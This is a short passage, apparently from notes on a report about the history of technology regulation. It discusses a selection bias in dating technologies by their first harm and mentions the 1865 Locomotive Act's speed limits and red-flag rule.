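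The procedure also has its own bias. If a government controls a technology so well that no large harm ever occurs, the technology has no date of first harm and drops out of the table. The report should therefore still list the six technologies left out, and note whether anyone had tried to control them. It should also include a note on the Locomotive Acts, though they count as a success here. The 1865 act limited vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag.
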